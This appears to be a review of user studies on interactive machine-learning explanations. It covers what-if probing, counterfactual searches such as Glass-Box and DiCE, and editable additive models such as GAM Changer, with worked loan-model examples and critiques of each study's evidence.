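Hoque and Mueller's experiment avoids part of the imbalance in information, because every participant could edit the inputs. Their tool, Outcome-Explorer, displays a model as a graph of causes and effects. In a graph for house prices, highway access and the amount of industry in an area influence the property tax, which influences the price. When the user changes highway access, the tax changes too, which avoids some of the unrealistic cases that come from changing one input alone. If the user sets the tax directly, the lines leading into it fade, because highway access and industry can no longer affect the price through the tax.

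Eighteen people without machine-learning expertise used both a reduced version of Outcome-Explorer and a screen that combined input boxes with charts from SHAP, a popular method for computing Shapley values. Both used the same predictive model. Participants had to reach a target, such as lowering a house's price from $35,000 to $25,000, while making the fewest and smallest changes they could.

Participants made an average of 5.68 changes to inputs that could not affect the outcome with the SHAP charts, compared with 3.00 with the graph. The charts showed that these inputs had zero importance, but some participants suspected that the inputs might matter later or act through other inputs. That suspicion was reasonable, as the example of the second bank's applicant shows, but the graph made clear that these inputs could not affect the outcome.

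Hoque and Mueller take the drop in wasted changes as a sign of better understanding, and participants rated their own understanding higher with the graph (6.11 out of 7) than with the charts (4.34). But the total number of changes did not fall significantly (10.21 with the graph, 12.74 with the charts), nor did the time, and trust was no higher. Participants did not answer any questions about the model that had right or wrong answers, and they could have avoided the useless inputs just by noticing which lines had faded. Still, the comparison suggests that what people gain from editing inputs depends on what else on the screen guides their next change.

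### Does probing lead to better decisions?

A loan officer who can change an application and watch the recommendation might be expected to notice when the model relies on an irrelevant detail. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested this idea on three tasks, with 1,296 online participants in each. In the first, participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial. In the second, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and in the third, they guessed a person's profession from a short biography.

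The static explanation coloured the inputs, or the most important words, according to which way they pushed the prediction. The interactive version either added a second profile that participants could edit with sliders and menus, or let them delete words from the biography. It also listed the weight of every input. People with the interactive version had everything the others had and more, so the information confound should have favoured interaction in this experiment.

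Making the explanations interactive made no difference to accuracy in any of the tasks. It also didn't reduce overreliance, since participants followed the model's wrong predictions about as often as they did with static explanations. But in the two tasks about defendants, participants rated the model's help as more useful when the explanations were interactive. Groups with interactive explanations took 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others.

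In the tasks about defendants, half of the cases came from a group missing from the model's training data, such as defendants under 25. The pretrial model was right on only 55% of those cases, so a better view of its reasoning could hardly have made people much more accurate. The results for the biographies are harder to explain this way, because the model was clearly more accurate there than people working alone. Its help during the task did raise their accuracy, but static explanations raised it as much as interactive ones.

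Liu and colleagues also asked participants which inputs had most influenced their own predictions about defendants. Those who had used interactive explanations were more likely to mention age in the pretrial task, and race and sex in the reoffending task. In the pretrial task, they were less likely to mention prior convictions, one of the inputs most closely related to the outcome. Liu and colleagues worry that interactive explanations may reinforce people's existing biases, although they note that race correlated with the outcome in the reoffending data.

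In a pilot study with 15 people, participants either left the controls alone or played with them excessively. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Before the main experiment, the researchers added an example video and a counter that reminded people to use the controls. These additions were evidently not enough, and people may need more than a demonstration to learn which changes are worth trying.

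Experts have done no better, so inexperience can't be the whole explanation. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024), Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues asked 18 machine-learning experts to check a bird classifier's labels. The classifier divides a photograph into a grid of 49 patches and compares them with patches from its training pictures. Participants saw the label it had chosen, along with matching patches from five similar birds, and decided whether to accept the label. In the interactive version, they could also select the patches the classifier should use, such as those showing the beak, and see whether the label changed. Half of the original labels were wrong.

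| Correct decisions | Static | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | 72.68% | 73.57% |
| When the label was right | 85.21% | 86.79% |
| When the label was wrong | 60.13% | 59.39% |

The overall difference was not significant. The comparison covered 1,400 decisions by only 18 people, so it could have missed a real effect of a few percentage points. But there was no sign of an effect on catching the classifier's mistakes, where it would have been most valuable.

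When a correct label stayed the same after participants' changes, they accepted it 91% of the time. When a wrong label stayed the same, they rejected it only 53% of the time, compared with 65% when their changes led the classifier to the correct answer. People apparently took a stable label as a sign that the classifier was right, but a classifier can make the same mistake from any part of the picture. Nguyen and colleagues give two likely reasons for their result. The classifier sometimes could not find the correct species wherever the user pointed it, and most of the birds were already well centred and easy to see, so redirecting the classifier could do little to help.

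Two more recent studies test the decisions people make with concept bottleneck models. The first stage of these neural networks detects features that have human names, such as a striped chest, and the second predicts the label from those features alone. The user can correct or change a feature and see what the second stage predicts. Neither study included a quiz about the model like the one in the admissions experiment, so they are more relevant to Liu and colleagues' result than to Cheng and colleagues'.

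In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 104 people played blackjack with advice from such a model. Only 23 of the 52 who had sliders for changing the features used them. When they did, they agreed with the model 87% of the time, against 77% otherwise, but their play was not significantly more accurate. Furby and colleagues took this as a sign of some misplaced trust. Only 29 of the 243 slider changes altered the recommended move, so players usually saw the same advice as before and had to guess what that meant.

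In a companion study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology diagnosed skin conditions from images. They agreed with the model's first diagnosis on 66% of the images where they used the sliders and 82% of the images where they didn't. The model was right on 70% of the images, and Furby and colleagues argue that using the sliders brought the doctors' trust closer to the model's actual accuracy. But the doctors may equally have used the sliders when they already doubted the diagnosis. Doctors who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't.

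*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger experiments, with 705 participants. Some sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and others told two species of sparrow apart. Each person saw ten items, and the model was right on eight of them. Two of the groups saw the same features, but only one could change them and get a new prediction.

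| Correct decisions | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| Model's label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and features | 83% | 82% |
| Label and features that the user could change | 83% | 83% |

People who could change the features were at most one percentage point more accurate than people who could only see them. About a third of those who could change the features never did. On the birds, those who made at least one change were right 86% of the time, significantly more often than people who saw only the label. But they chose to make changes, so they may have been more careful to begin with. Bogani and colleagues reply that if care explained the difference, these people should also have done better on the emails, and they did not. This is a reasonable argument, but care may have helped less on the emails, because whether a feature such as "time pressure" was present was partly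 a matter of opinion.

The participants' changes to the bird features suggest another explanation. They changed a feature 33% of the time when the model had detected it wrongly, but only 5% of the time when the model was correct. Someone who saw that the model had missed a sparrow's striped chest could switch that feature on and get a prediction based on better information. This is a good use of the controls, and it can improve a decision even if the user learns nothing about how the model weighs a striped chest against a white throat.

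## Asking for counterfactuals on the user's own terms

A system that generates counterfactuals searches for changes to the input that would alter the model's output, so people don't have to find them by trial and error. An interactive system also lets people restrict the search. For example, a refused applicant who can't earn more this year could ask what else would have led to approval.

### Inside Glass-Box

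Sokol and Flach built Glass-Box to answer such requests. They trained its decision tree on 13 details from the German credit data, a public set of 1,000 loan applicants labelled as good or bad risks. Users talk to Glass-Box through a Google voice-assistant kit, or through a web page where they can type questions and reread the conversation. At first people had to recite all 13 details, which they found hard, so Sokol and Flach printed cards for ten fictional applicants. A user scanned a card to take on that person's role, and could then change a detail by saying, for instance, "I am 27 years old, not 45."

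A made-up tree with three rules shows how the system finds its answers. Income and debt are in thousands of euros.

1. If income is under 30, reject.
2. Otherwise, if debt is at most 10, accept.
3. Otherwise, accept applicants aged 40 or over and reject the rest.

For example, the model rejects an applicant aged 27 with an income of 35 and a debt of 15. The income is high enough, but the debt is too high for rule 2 and the applicant is too young for rule 3.

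Glass-Box treats each test in the tree as a yes-or-no condition and describes every leaf, or end point, by the answers that lead to it. It compares the applicant's leaf with each leaf that has the opposite decision and counts the conditions with different answers. It doesn't count conditions that appear on only one of the two paths.

| Leaf | Income at least 30? | Debt at most 10? | Aged 40 or over? | Decision | Distance from the applicant's leaf |
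|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | No | – | – | Reject | – |
| Low debt | Yes | Yes | – | Accept | 1 |
| High debt, older | Yes | No | Yes | Accept | 1 |
| High debt, younger (the applicant) | Yes | No | No | Reject | – |

Both accepting leaves are one change away. Sokol and Flach point out that leaves further away in the tree may also need just one change, so checking only the neighbouring leaf can miss them. Here the neighbouring leaf is for people aged 40 or over, and a 27-year-old applicant can't change their age. The low-debt leaf branches off earlier, and the applicant could reach it by reducing their debt.

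The count ignores conditions that only one path tests, so it can miss a change the applicant needs to make. Suppose the same applicant earned 25. Their leaf would be "low income", which differs from the low-debt leaf in one condition. But raising their income to 30 would not be enough, since they would still have a debt of 15. So a system that uses this distance also has to check each proposed change against the applicant's own details.

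### What a second question brings out

Glass-Box users can ask for any counterfactual, rule out a feature, insist on a feature, or propose a case of their own. For the 27-year-old applicant, the queries work like this:

| Query | Restriction on the search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Why?" | None | Accepted if debt were 10 or less |
| "Why despite debt?" | Debt must stay the same | Accepted if aged 40 or over |
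| "Why given age?" | Age must change | Accepted if aged 40 or over |
| "Why given income?" | Income must change | No counterfactual |
| "What if debt were 12?" | The user chooses the case | Still rejected |

The two accepting leaves are equally close, so either could come first. The debt answer is true, but an applicant who saw it first and stopped there would think debt was the only reason they were refused. They would not learn that a 40-year-old with the same income and debt would have got the loan.

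Asking "Why despite debt?" exposes the age rule. The applicant can also find the rule without suspecting anything about age by asking "Why?" twice, because Glass-Box goes through its counterfactuals from shortest to longest and tells the user when there are none left.

A user can also ask directly whether the decision is fair. The system then looks for a counterfactual that depends on a protected feature, meaning that discrimination based on it is illegal. Sokol and Flach marked these features by hand. With age among them, the system would report the age rule as unfair treatment.

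The income rule is harder to find. "Why given income?" returns nothing because this applicant already earns enough, so the applicant might conclude that income doesn't matter. But users can ask "What if?" about a counterfactual. Starting from the accepted version with a debt of 10, the applicant could ask what would happen with an income of 29, and the answer would be a rejection.

By then the applicant would have discovered all three rules. Anyone who had read the tree, which prints in three lines, would know them too. Questions might have an advantage with a larger tree, which would be harder to read, but finding out would take an experiment. Sokol and Flach (2018) announced one in *Glass-Box*, for the conference where they first demonstrated the system. They planned to give attendees a questionnaire about the reasons for a decision and compare Glass-Box's counterfactuals with the tree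 itself.

### Feedback from a conference and a festival

In their later paper, Sokol and Flach report only informal feedback from demonstrations of Glass-Box at that conference and at a public research festival. They did not test whether it helped anyone understand the loan model. They spoke to six experts and 11 festival visitors, all of whom had shown an interest in the device and agreed to talk about it afterwards.

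Most participants enjoyed asking questions aloud, though some found the synthetic voice "slow" or "clunky" and switched to reading the answers. Many were satisfied with the explanations and said the personalised ones, unlike the default, gave them the information they wanted. This is some evidence that people like restricting the search for counterfactuals. Others disliked being unable to argue with the system or persuade it that their case was more complicated.

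Sokol and Flach also noticed that people tended to apply an explanation for one applicant to others who seemed similar. In the made-up tree, the 27-year-old might tell a friend that the bank lends to anyone with a debt of 10 or less. If the friend earns 28, paying off debt won't help. A counterfactual shows only what would change one person's result, so it leaves out the conditions that person already meets.

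They advise against building such a system just to study explanations, because the speech and language parts took a great deal of work and each new data set needs its own annotations and possibly a newly trained language component. They recommend "Wizard of Oz" studies instead, in which a hidden person acts as the interface. This would also keep a clunky voice from affecting what people think of the explanations.

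The risk Sokol and Flach describe in most detail is that users could copy the model or learn to game it. Each counterfactual from Glass-Box reveals an exact threshold in the tree, so someone who asked enough questions could reconstruct the whole tree, and would then get full marks on any test of objective understanding. They suggest limiting the number of questions for people the operator doesn't trust, adding random noise to the thresholds, or replacing numbers with phrases such as "slightly older". All three would also make it harder for an honest applicant to learn how the model works.

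### Searching a black box

Glass-Box can read its counterfactuals off the tree. With a black-box model there is nothing to read, so a program has to try out altered cases and look for the closest one with a different prediction. Tompkins, Singh and Miller, in *The Effect of Diversity in Counterfactual Machine Learning Explanations*, give the standard form of the search:

minimise over c: yloss(f(c), y′) + d(x, c)

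Here x is the original case, c is the altered case, f is the model and y′ is the prediction the user wants. The first term is large when the model doesn't give that prediction for c, and the second is the distance between the two cases.

A single result can hide other routes to approval, just as the debt answer hid the age rule. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore search for a whole set at once. Their method is called DiCE, and *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) writes out what it minimises for a set of k counterfactuals:

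(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ × diversity(c₁, …, cₖ)

The first two terms are averages of the ones above, with y now standing for the desired prediction. The third term rewards differences between the counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals a distance d apart, the diversity is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 if they are identical and 0.75 if d is 1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much closeness and diversity count.

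Users can influence the search through the distance. Kölmel and colleagues switched off the diversity term and gave each feature a weight:

distance = Σ wᵢ × |new valueᵢ − old valueᵢ| / rangeᵢ

Dividing by the range puts euros and years on the same scale. Suppose that debts in the data range over 50 (thousand euros) and ages over 60 years. The 27-year-old's two counterfactuals then have these distances:

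| Counterfactual | Change divided by range | Distance with equal weights | Distance with weight 3 on debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt from 15 to 10 | 5/50 = 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Age from 27 to 40 | 13/60 = 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

With equal weights, the search ranks the lower-debt answer first. If the user triples the weight on debt, the age answer comes first, although the model and the applicant haven't changed. Excluding debt has the same effect as asking Glass-Box "Why despite debt?"

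### Does it help to control the search?

Kölmel and colleagues tested whether this kind of control improves understanding, in an experiment designed for informational parity. Their 64 participants were students of technical subjects, nearly half of them in computer science. They were non-experts mainly in that almost all knew little or nothing about explainable AI.

The researchers invented the data and named the features A to F so that participants could not rely on prior beliefs. A, B and C affected the outcome, F, while D and E were related to each other but had no effect on F. After a tutorial, participants had 30 minutes to work out these relationships from ten cases and their counterfactuals. They could choose a case, press a button to get ten counterfactuals for it from a random forest model, and press again as often as they liked.

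Every group had these functions. The groups differed only in who chose the weights:

- In the fixed group, all features had equal weight throughout.
- In the system-randomised group, the program picked new weights for each request and sometimes excluded a feature. Participants could see the settings but not change them.
- In the user-controlled group, participants set the weights with sliders and could exclude any feature.

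| Average | Fixed | System-randomised | User-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration score (cases chosen plus sets requested) | 62.6 | 98.6 | 124.1 |
| Seconds per case | 65 | 114 | 52 |
| Objective understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-reported understanding (1–7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

People with control explored about twice as much as those in the fixed group but learned no more. They found the task more demanding than the fixed group did, and more frustrating than either other group did. All three groups were about equally satisfied with the explanations.

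The sliders may explain some of the frustration. According to one passage in the paper, moving a slider down made a feature more likely to change, until the lowest setting excluded it completely. Another passage implies that the sliders worked the other way round. If the instructions were equally confusing, participants could have spent much of their half hour working out the controls.

Even with good sliders, participants would have gained little from control in this task. Changing D or E adds distance without helping to alter the prediction, so counterfactuals with equal weights should mostly leave those two features unchanged. A participant in the fixed group could spot the irrelevant features by seeing which columns stayed empty.

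Participants with control could have run a neater test by excluding A, B and C. The search should then have failed, showing that D and E could not change the outcome by themselves. These participants excluded features in 33% of the possible instances, compared with 14% in the system-randomised group. Kölmel and colleagues think they did this to simplify the task. Whether some of them were testing an idea can't be determined from the counts.

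The labels also removed a main reason for wanting control. Applicants can't change their age, so they have good reason to exclude it, but nobody has a personal reason to keep feature C fixed. The experiment did not measure whether control helps applicants find a change they can make, which it might do even if it teaches them nothing more about the model.

### How much the null result rules out

With about 21 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects. Judging by the averages and spread of the scores, having control rather than fixed settings could have lowered objective understanding by up to about 1.2 points or raised it by up to 0.6. A small benefit is possible, but one as large as the benefit from editing inputs in the admissions experiment, about two questions in twelve, is unlikely.

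All three groups also scored well, which left less room for improvement. Of the ten points, five were for identifying the features that affected F, three for predicting the outcome for new cases, and two for choosing the change most likely to reverse an outcome. If each feature was worth one point, someone guessing every answer would have scored about 4.7. The participants had clearly learned something, but a harder model might have shown larger differences between the groups.

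(The published table seems to have swapped two rows, since it gives an average of 2.45 for the two questions about reversing an outcome. This doesn't affect the totals.)

The groups had only roughly the same information. The fixed group could request as many counterfactuals as they wanted, but always with the same weights, so they never saw what the search would find if it could not change A. They also requested fewer sets. The averages imply very roughly 30 per person, compared with more than 70 in each of the other groups. Both differences gave the other groups access to more information, yet they did no better, so it is less likely that the imbalance hid a benefit of control.

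All the participants interacted with the explanations, since even the fixed group chose cases and requested new counterfactuals. The experiment therefore compares different amounts of control over the settings. Testing interaction against no interaction would have required a fourth group that received a printed set of cases and counterfactuals.

The ratings are harder to interpret. Participants in the fixed group rated their understanding 1.2 points higher than those with control, and Kölmel and colleagues suggest this reflects an illusion of explanatory depth. But the fixed group's average was 4.27 out of 7, which isn't obviously too high for people who answered most of the questions correctly. The people with control may instead have rated themselves too low because they had struggled with the sliders. In the admissions experiment, people who could edit the inputs rated their understanding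 higher than others, so control doesn't always lower confidence. The effect may depend on how easily people can see what the controls do.

### More counterfactuals

Two other experiments found clear benefits from counterfactuals, but each varied something different. Bove's doctoral thesis, *Conception et évaluation d'interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique* (2023), compared one counterfactual with many. The 109 people in the analysis knew little about AI or finance. They read about a freelance designer whose loan application a model had rejected. One group saw a single counterfactual, and a second saw 23. A third saw the same 23, along with sorting and filtering tools and labels showing how feasible each change was.

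Seven questions concerned a counterfactual that all three groups could see. The group that saw only that counterfactual got 4.16 right on average, compared with 5.14 for the group with 23 counterfactuals and 5.0 for the group with the extra tools. On the full set of 14 questions, which only the two groups with larger displays had the information to answer, the tools made almost no difference (9.66 with them, 9.78 without).

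This fits with the result from Kölmel and colleagues, in that scores improved with more information but not with more ways to handle the same information. The improvement is still a little surprising, because people who saw one counterfactual already had what they needed to answer the seven questions. Perhaps seeing many examples made it clearer what a counterfactual is. Of the people who saw only one, 11 complained that the screen gave no explanation, compared with two in each of the other groups. That group was also more likely to add their own reasons, such as that Swann ought to open a savings account.

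Bove's test measured whether participants could read the explanation on the screen, which is narrower than knowing the model. They kept the screen open while they agreed or disagreed with statements about what it showed, such as that the model would have approved Swann if the loan had been ten months shorter. Someone could answer correctly by finding the right card, without being able to predict the decision for any other applicant.

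The larger sets also caused a new mistake. Fifteen people combined changes from different counterfactuals, as if Swann needed all of them. One thought the best course was to borrow less, find a new job and wait ten years, although each change came from a separate counterfactual and was enough by itself. Seven of the 15 had the sorting and filtering tools, so the tools hardly reduced this mistake.

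An experiment that did use new applicants suggests that a few counterfactuals may be better than many. Tompkins and colleagues analysed the answers of 208 online participants who studied eight credit applicants with zero, one, two, four or eight counterfactuals each. The participants then predicted the model's decisions for eight other applicants, without any counterfactuals, and chose the features most likely to change each decision. Those who saw two counterfactuals per applicant showed better understanding than those who saw one, four or eight. Making the counterfactuals differ more in the features they changed had no effect, which counts against the idea behind DiCE that diverse sets help people understand a model.

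Bove's participants could look back at all 23 examples, while these participants had to learn from the examples and remember what they learned. Each applicant had 23 features, so eight counterfactuals meant taking in a large table eight times. Bove also did not test a small set, so 23 examples may have been better than one but worse than two.

### Counterfactuals that take the user's limits into account

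*The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which players feed an alien called a Shub. Players choose how many leaves of five plants to give it within a budget, and a model predicts whether the diet is healthy. Only three of the plants matter. As in the experiment with features A to F, nobody could know the answer in advance.

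The researchers analysed data from 70 players in three groups. One group got no explanations. Players in the other two entered the range of leaves they were willing to use for each plant and got counterfactuals within those limits. One of these groups got them from DiCE and the other from a method called UFCE, which identifies the most informative features and looks for nearby solutions that change one, two or three of them.

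Both groups with explanations were better than the control group at saying which plants mattered, and they did not differ significantly from each other. The UFCE players scored highest in the game, followed by the DiCE players and then the control group. Trust in the system was about the same in all three groups.

Both explanation groups in this experiment gave feedback in the form of ranges. The experiment compared giving people counterfactuals with giving them no explanation, and one search method with another. It therefore doesn't show that counterfactuals work better with user feedback than without it, although Kölmel and colleagues cite it for that claim. To find out what the feedback contributed, Suffian and colleagues would have needed a group that got counterfactuals from the same method but couldn't set the ranges.

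The game score is also a doubtful measure of understanding, because players could improve it by following the suggestions. UFCE players said they relied on the suggestions more than DiCE players did and found them easier to act on. Better suggestions would explain their higher scores even if they had learned no more about the plants. Naming the relevant plants is a better test of learning, and the two groups did about equally well on it, although a moderate difference could easily go undetected with groups of 20 and 26 people.

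## Reading a glass-box model part by part

What-if queries and counterfactuals show what a model does with one case at a time. An additive model also lets people look at the model itself, because it consists mainly of one curve per input, and each curve can be plotted.

### One curve per input

Statisticians call this a generalised additive model. Modern versions can also include terms for pairs of inputs:

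score = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant, fᵢ is the curve for one input, and fᵢⱼ covers two inputs whose effects depend on each other. When the model predicts a probability p, the score is usually the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so a score of 0 means a probability of one half.

Suppose a bank trains such a model to predict whether applicants will repay. It has no pair terms, and the constant is 0. For one applicant, the three curves give these values:

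| Input | Value | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 30,000 euros | −0.4 |
| Time in current job | 4 years | +0.9 |
| Debt | 10,000 euros | −1.2 |
| Total | | −0.7 |

The predicted probability of repayment is 1/(1 + e^0.7), or about 0.33. If the debt curve is at −0.2 for a debt of 5,000 euros, paying off half the debt would raise the score to 0.3 and the probability to 0.57. The same change would also raise any other applicant's score by 1.0, but the probability might rise much less. If the score went from 2.0 to 3.0, the probability would rise only from 0.88 to 0.95.

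An Explainable Boosting Machine is an additive model that learns its curves without assuming their shape. The training program divides each input's values into bins, such as incomes between 30,000 and 32,000 euros, and starts with flat curves. It then adjusts one curve at a time to reduce the errors in the current predictions. If applicants in one income bin repaid more often than the model predicted, the program raises the income curve slightly in that bin. Next it uses the remaining errors to correct the debt curve, then the curve for years in the job, and then it returns to income. After many small corrections, each curve is a staircase with one step per bin.

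Pair terms make the model harder to read. *InstaSHAP* (2025) notes that a heat map can show a pair term, but once a pair term includes debt, the debt curve alone no longer gives the full effect of a change in debt. A model with 36 inputs has 630 possible pairs, and *InstaSHAP* extends the formula to groups of three or more inputs, which are even harder to draw.

If an additive model has no pair terms, a printout of its curves shows the whole model. An interactive display can't add information about the model, but it can make that information easier to find and show the data beside it. Such models would therefore suit an experiment on exploration in which both groups get the same information about the model, one from a printout of the curves and the other from an interactive display of them.

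### Browsing the curves

Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019), in *Gamut*, built an interactive display of this kind. They first asked nine machine-learning researchers and practitioners what people should be able to ask a model, and designed three linked views around the answers:

- The first view shows the curves, with a histogram under each to show how many cases have each value. Moving the mouse along a curve shows the prediction for the selected case at other values, which amounts to a what-if query.
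- The second breaks down a prediction into its contributions, sorted from largest to smallest, and places a second case beside it for comparison.
- The third is a table of the data that users can sort, filter or search for similar cases.

Their example is a model that predicts almost the same price for two houses, $190,606 and $188,620. The first has a quality rating of 8, which adds $22,295 to its price, while the second has a rating of 6, which takes off $14,340. The other inputs must therefore raise the second house's price by almost $35,000 relative to the first's. Someone who saw only the two prices might think each input had about the same effect on both houses.

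Twelve data scientists at a large technology company tried Gamut. Half had only a year's experience of machine learning. Each wrote down some guesses about two models, then explored them and worked through about ten prepared questions per model. Hohman and colleagues report that everyone answered both the prepared questions and their own. The less experienced participants preferred the breakdowns of single predictions, the more experienced ones used the curves more, and the most expert moved easily between the two. One participant noticed from a breakdown that many small contributions can add up to a sizeable share of a prediction, so looking only at the top few inputs isn't enough.

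When Hohman and colleagues asked about interactivity, participants said they couldn't imagine answering the questions without it, even though the usual practice at the time was to flip through printed curves. But the researchers had written the questions to exercise Gamut's features, and no group worked from a printout. The researchers also noticed that participants were eager to explain whatever the charts showed without first asking whether it was correct.

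### How asthma came to lower the risk

The best-known discovery in an additive model concerns pneumonia. In the mid-1990s, researchers compared methods for predicting which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but Caruana (2017) recounted in a talk that the team decided the networks were not safe to use on patients. Another method, which learned readable rules, had found that pneumonia patients with asthma were at lower risk.

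The pattern was real. Doctors considered patients with asthma to be at very high risk, so they treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. These patients also tended to seek help sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that kept their risk low. The neural networks had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could inspect them to check.

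Researchers at Microsoft and Cornell later trained an additive model on the same data. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of another talk, reports that the model was as accurate as the best of the old neural networks and that the asthma effect was easy to see. The researchers already knew about asthma, so this doesn't show that a newcomer would have noticed it. The other patterns they found are better evidence. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, lists histories of chest pain and heart disease, which also appeared to lower the risk. Caruana thinks the model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

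### Redrawing a curve

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool for making such repairs. Users select part of a curve and flatten it, smooth it or force it to rise steadily. Because these edits change the model, GAM Changer is a tool for interactive machine learning.

With a physician on the team, Wang and colleagues used it on the pneumonia model. They removed the effect of asthma, so that the model treats patients with asthma as average, and they acknowledge that the true risk may be higher. The predicted risk also dropped sharply after age 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger, so they raised it to match the risk for slightly younger patients. The display showed that this second edit affected 28 patients in the sample, disproportionately women, and led the model to misclassify two more of them as likely to die.

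Another physician on the team edited a model that predicts whether children will need treatment for sepsis. The temperature curve dipped between 103 and 104°F, which slightly lowered the predicted risk for children with a high fever. The team suspected that doctors had been waiting to see whether medicine would bring the fever down, so treatment came too late to count in the model. The physician flattened the dip. Someone without medical training could have seen the dip but would have struggled to judge whether it was a mistake.

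Even people who read a curve the same way may disagree about what to do about it. Seven data scientists who already used additive models at work tried GAM Changer on a model of loan repayment. One curve showed that applicants with almost no debt were less likely to repay than those with a little. Five thought this made sense, since people without debt may have little experience with loans. But two of them removed the pattern, one because they thought a model shouldn't penalize people for having no debt. A third kept it, and a fourth wanted to consult finance experts first.

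All seven users gave the tool the highest possible rating for enjoyment. Wang and colleagues did not test what these users had learned about the model, or whether the physicians' edits led to better care.

### What people can't read off a curve

The curves of an additive model describe it exactly, but they can mislead people who take them as a description of the data or of the world. One reason is that inputs that vary together can share an effect in many ways. Suppose everyone in a bank's data started their current job at 25, so that age always equals 25 plus years in the job. These two models then fit the data equally well:

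| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Each year in the job | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Each year of age | 0 | +0.1 |
| Constant | 0 | −2.5 |
| Score at age 35, after 10 years in the job | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Score at age 50, new to the job | 0 | 2.5 |

Someone reading the charts would conclude that age matters in Model B but not in Model A. Both conclusions are right about the models, but neither shows whether older people are more likely to repay. The difference matters for a 50-year-old applicant who has just changed jobs, because Model A gives a probability of 0.50 and Model B gives 0.92.

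The same problem can hide discrimination. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) describes a model that looks unbiased because its curve for race is flat, although the training method has moved the effect of race into a related input, such as zip code. One remedy is to let people compare many models that fit about equally well, as the tool in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) does. Comparing them gives people information that a printout of one model lacks, but there can be a great many such models, and it is still unclear how people could take them all in.

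Curves are also unreliable where there are few cases. In the sepsis model, the predicted risk fell when a child's blood pressure was very low, the opposite of what the physician expected. Only 19 of the 5,000 children in the sample had readings in the lowest range, and most of those readings were probably errors. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which fits Explainable Boosting Machines to genetic sequences, advises readers to find where a curve changes and check how many cases support the change. A histogram under the curve shows the number of cases, but it helps only if people look at it.

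As in the asthma case, a curve, like the result of a what-if query, does not show what causes an outcome. Paying off debt would raise a loan applicant's score but might not make them any more likely to repay the loan.

### Data scientists misread the charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists notice problems like these. They interviewed six practitioners about common faults in data and models, then planted examples in a census data set used to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Eleven data scientists explored the data and a model in a programming notebook. Six had charts of an additive model, and five had SHAP charts of a black-box model of similar accuracy. The researchers counted a problem as found if a participant expressed any confusion or suspicion about it.

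| Planted problem | Found by (of 11) |
|---|---|
| The average age, 38, replaced the real age of some high earners | 4 |
| Three names for the same kind of employer | 1 |
| Two inputs recorded the same information about education | 3 |
| Arbitrary ranges for weekly working hours | 3 |
| The data came from 1994 | 10 |
| Charts of 20 wrong predictions were too little to improve the model from | 8 |

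Participants found about two and a half of the six problems on average. The last two problems required general caution about data more than close reading of a curve. On the first four, participants together found 11 of a possible 44. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

The false ages produced a spike at 38, much like the dip at the average glucose value that revealed a fault in Prospector's diabetes model. One participant saw the spike, admitted not knowing the reason for it, and decided that it "makes sense" because the chart clearly showed it. Others trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

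In a follow-up survey, 197 people with machine-learning experience saw static charts from one of the two tools. For about half of them, the researchers had rearranged the input names in some charts so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. Those who saw the additive model's charts answered more questions about them correctly and found the task less demanding than those who saw SHAP charts. But few people using either tool could explain what the score on the charts meant:

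| Explanation of the score | Chart of one prediction | Chart of one input | Ranking of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Wrong | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

Many thought the score was the model's prediction or the true outcome. In the bank example, someone making the first mistake would take the −1.2 for debt as the prediction for the applicant. Some who only repeated the axis title may have understood more than they wrote, but about half gave wrong answers.

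The rearranged names made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less willing to deploy it. Across all the groups, about two-thirds rated it favourably for deployment. People with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. Those who felt surer that they understood the charts also tended to read them better.

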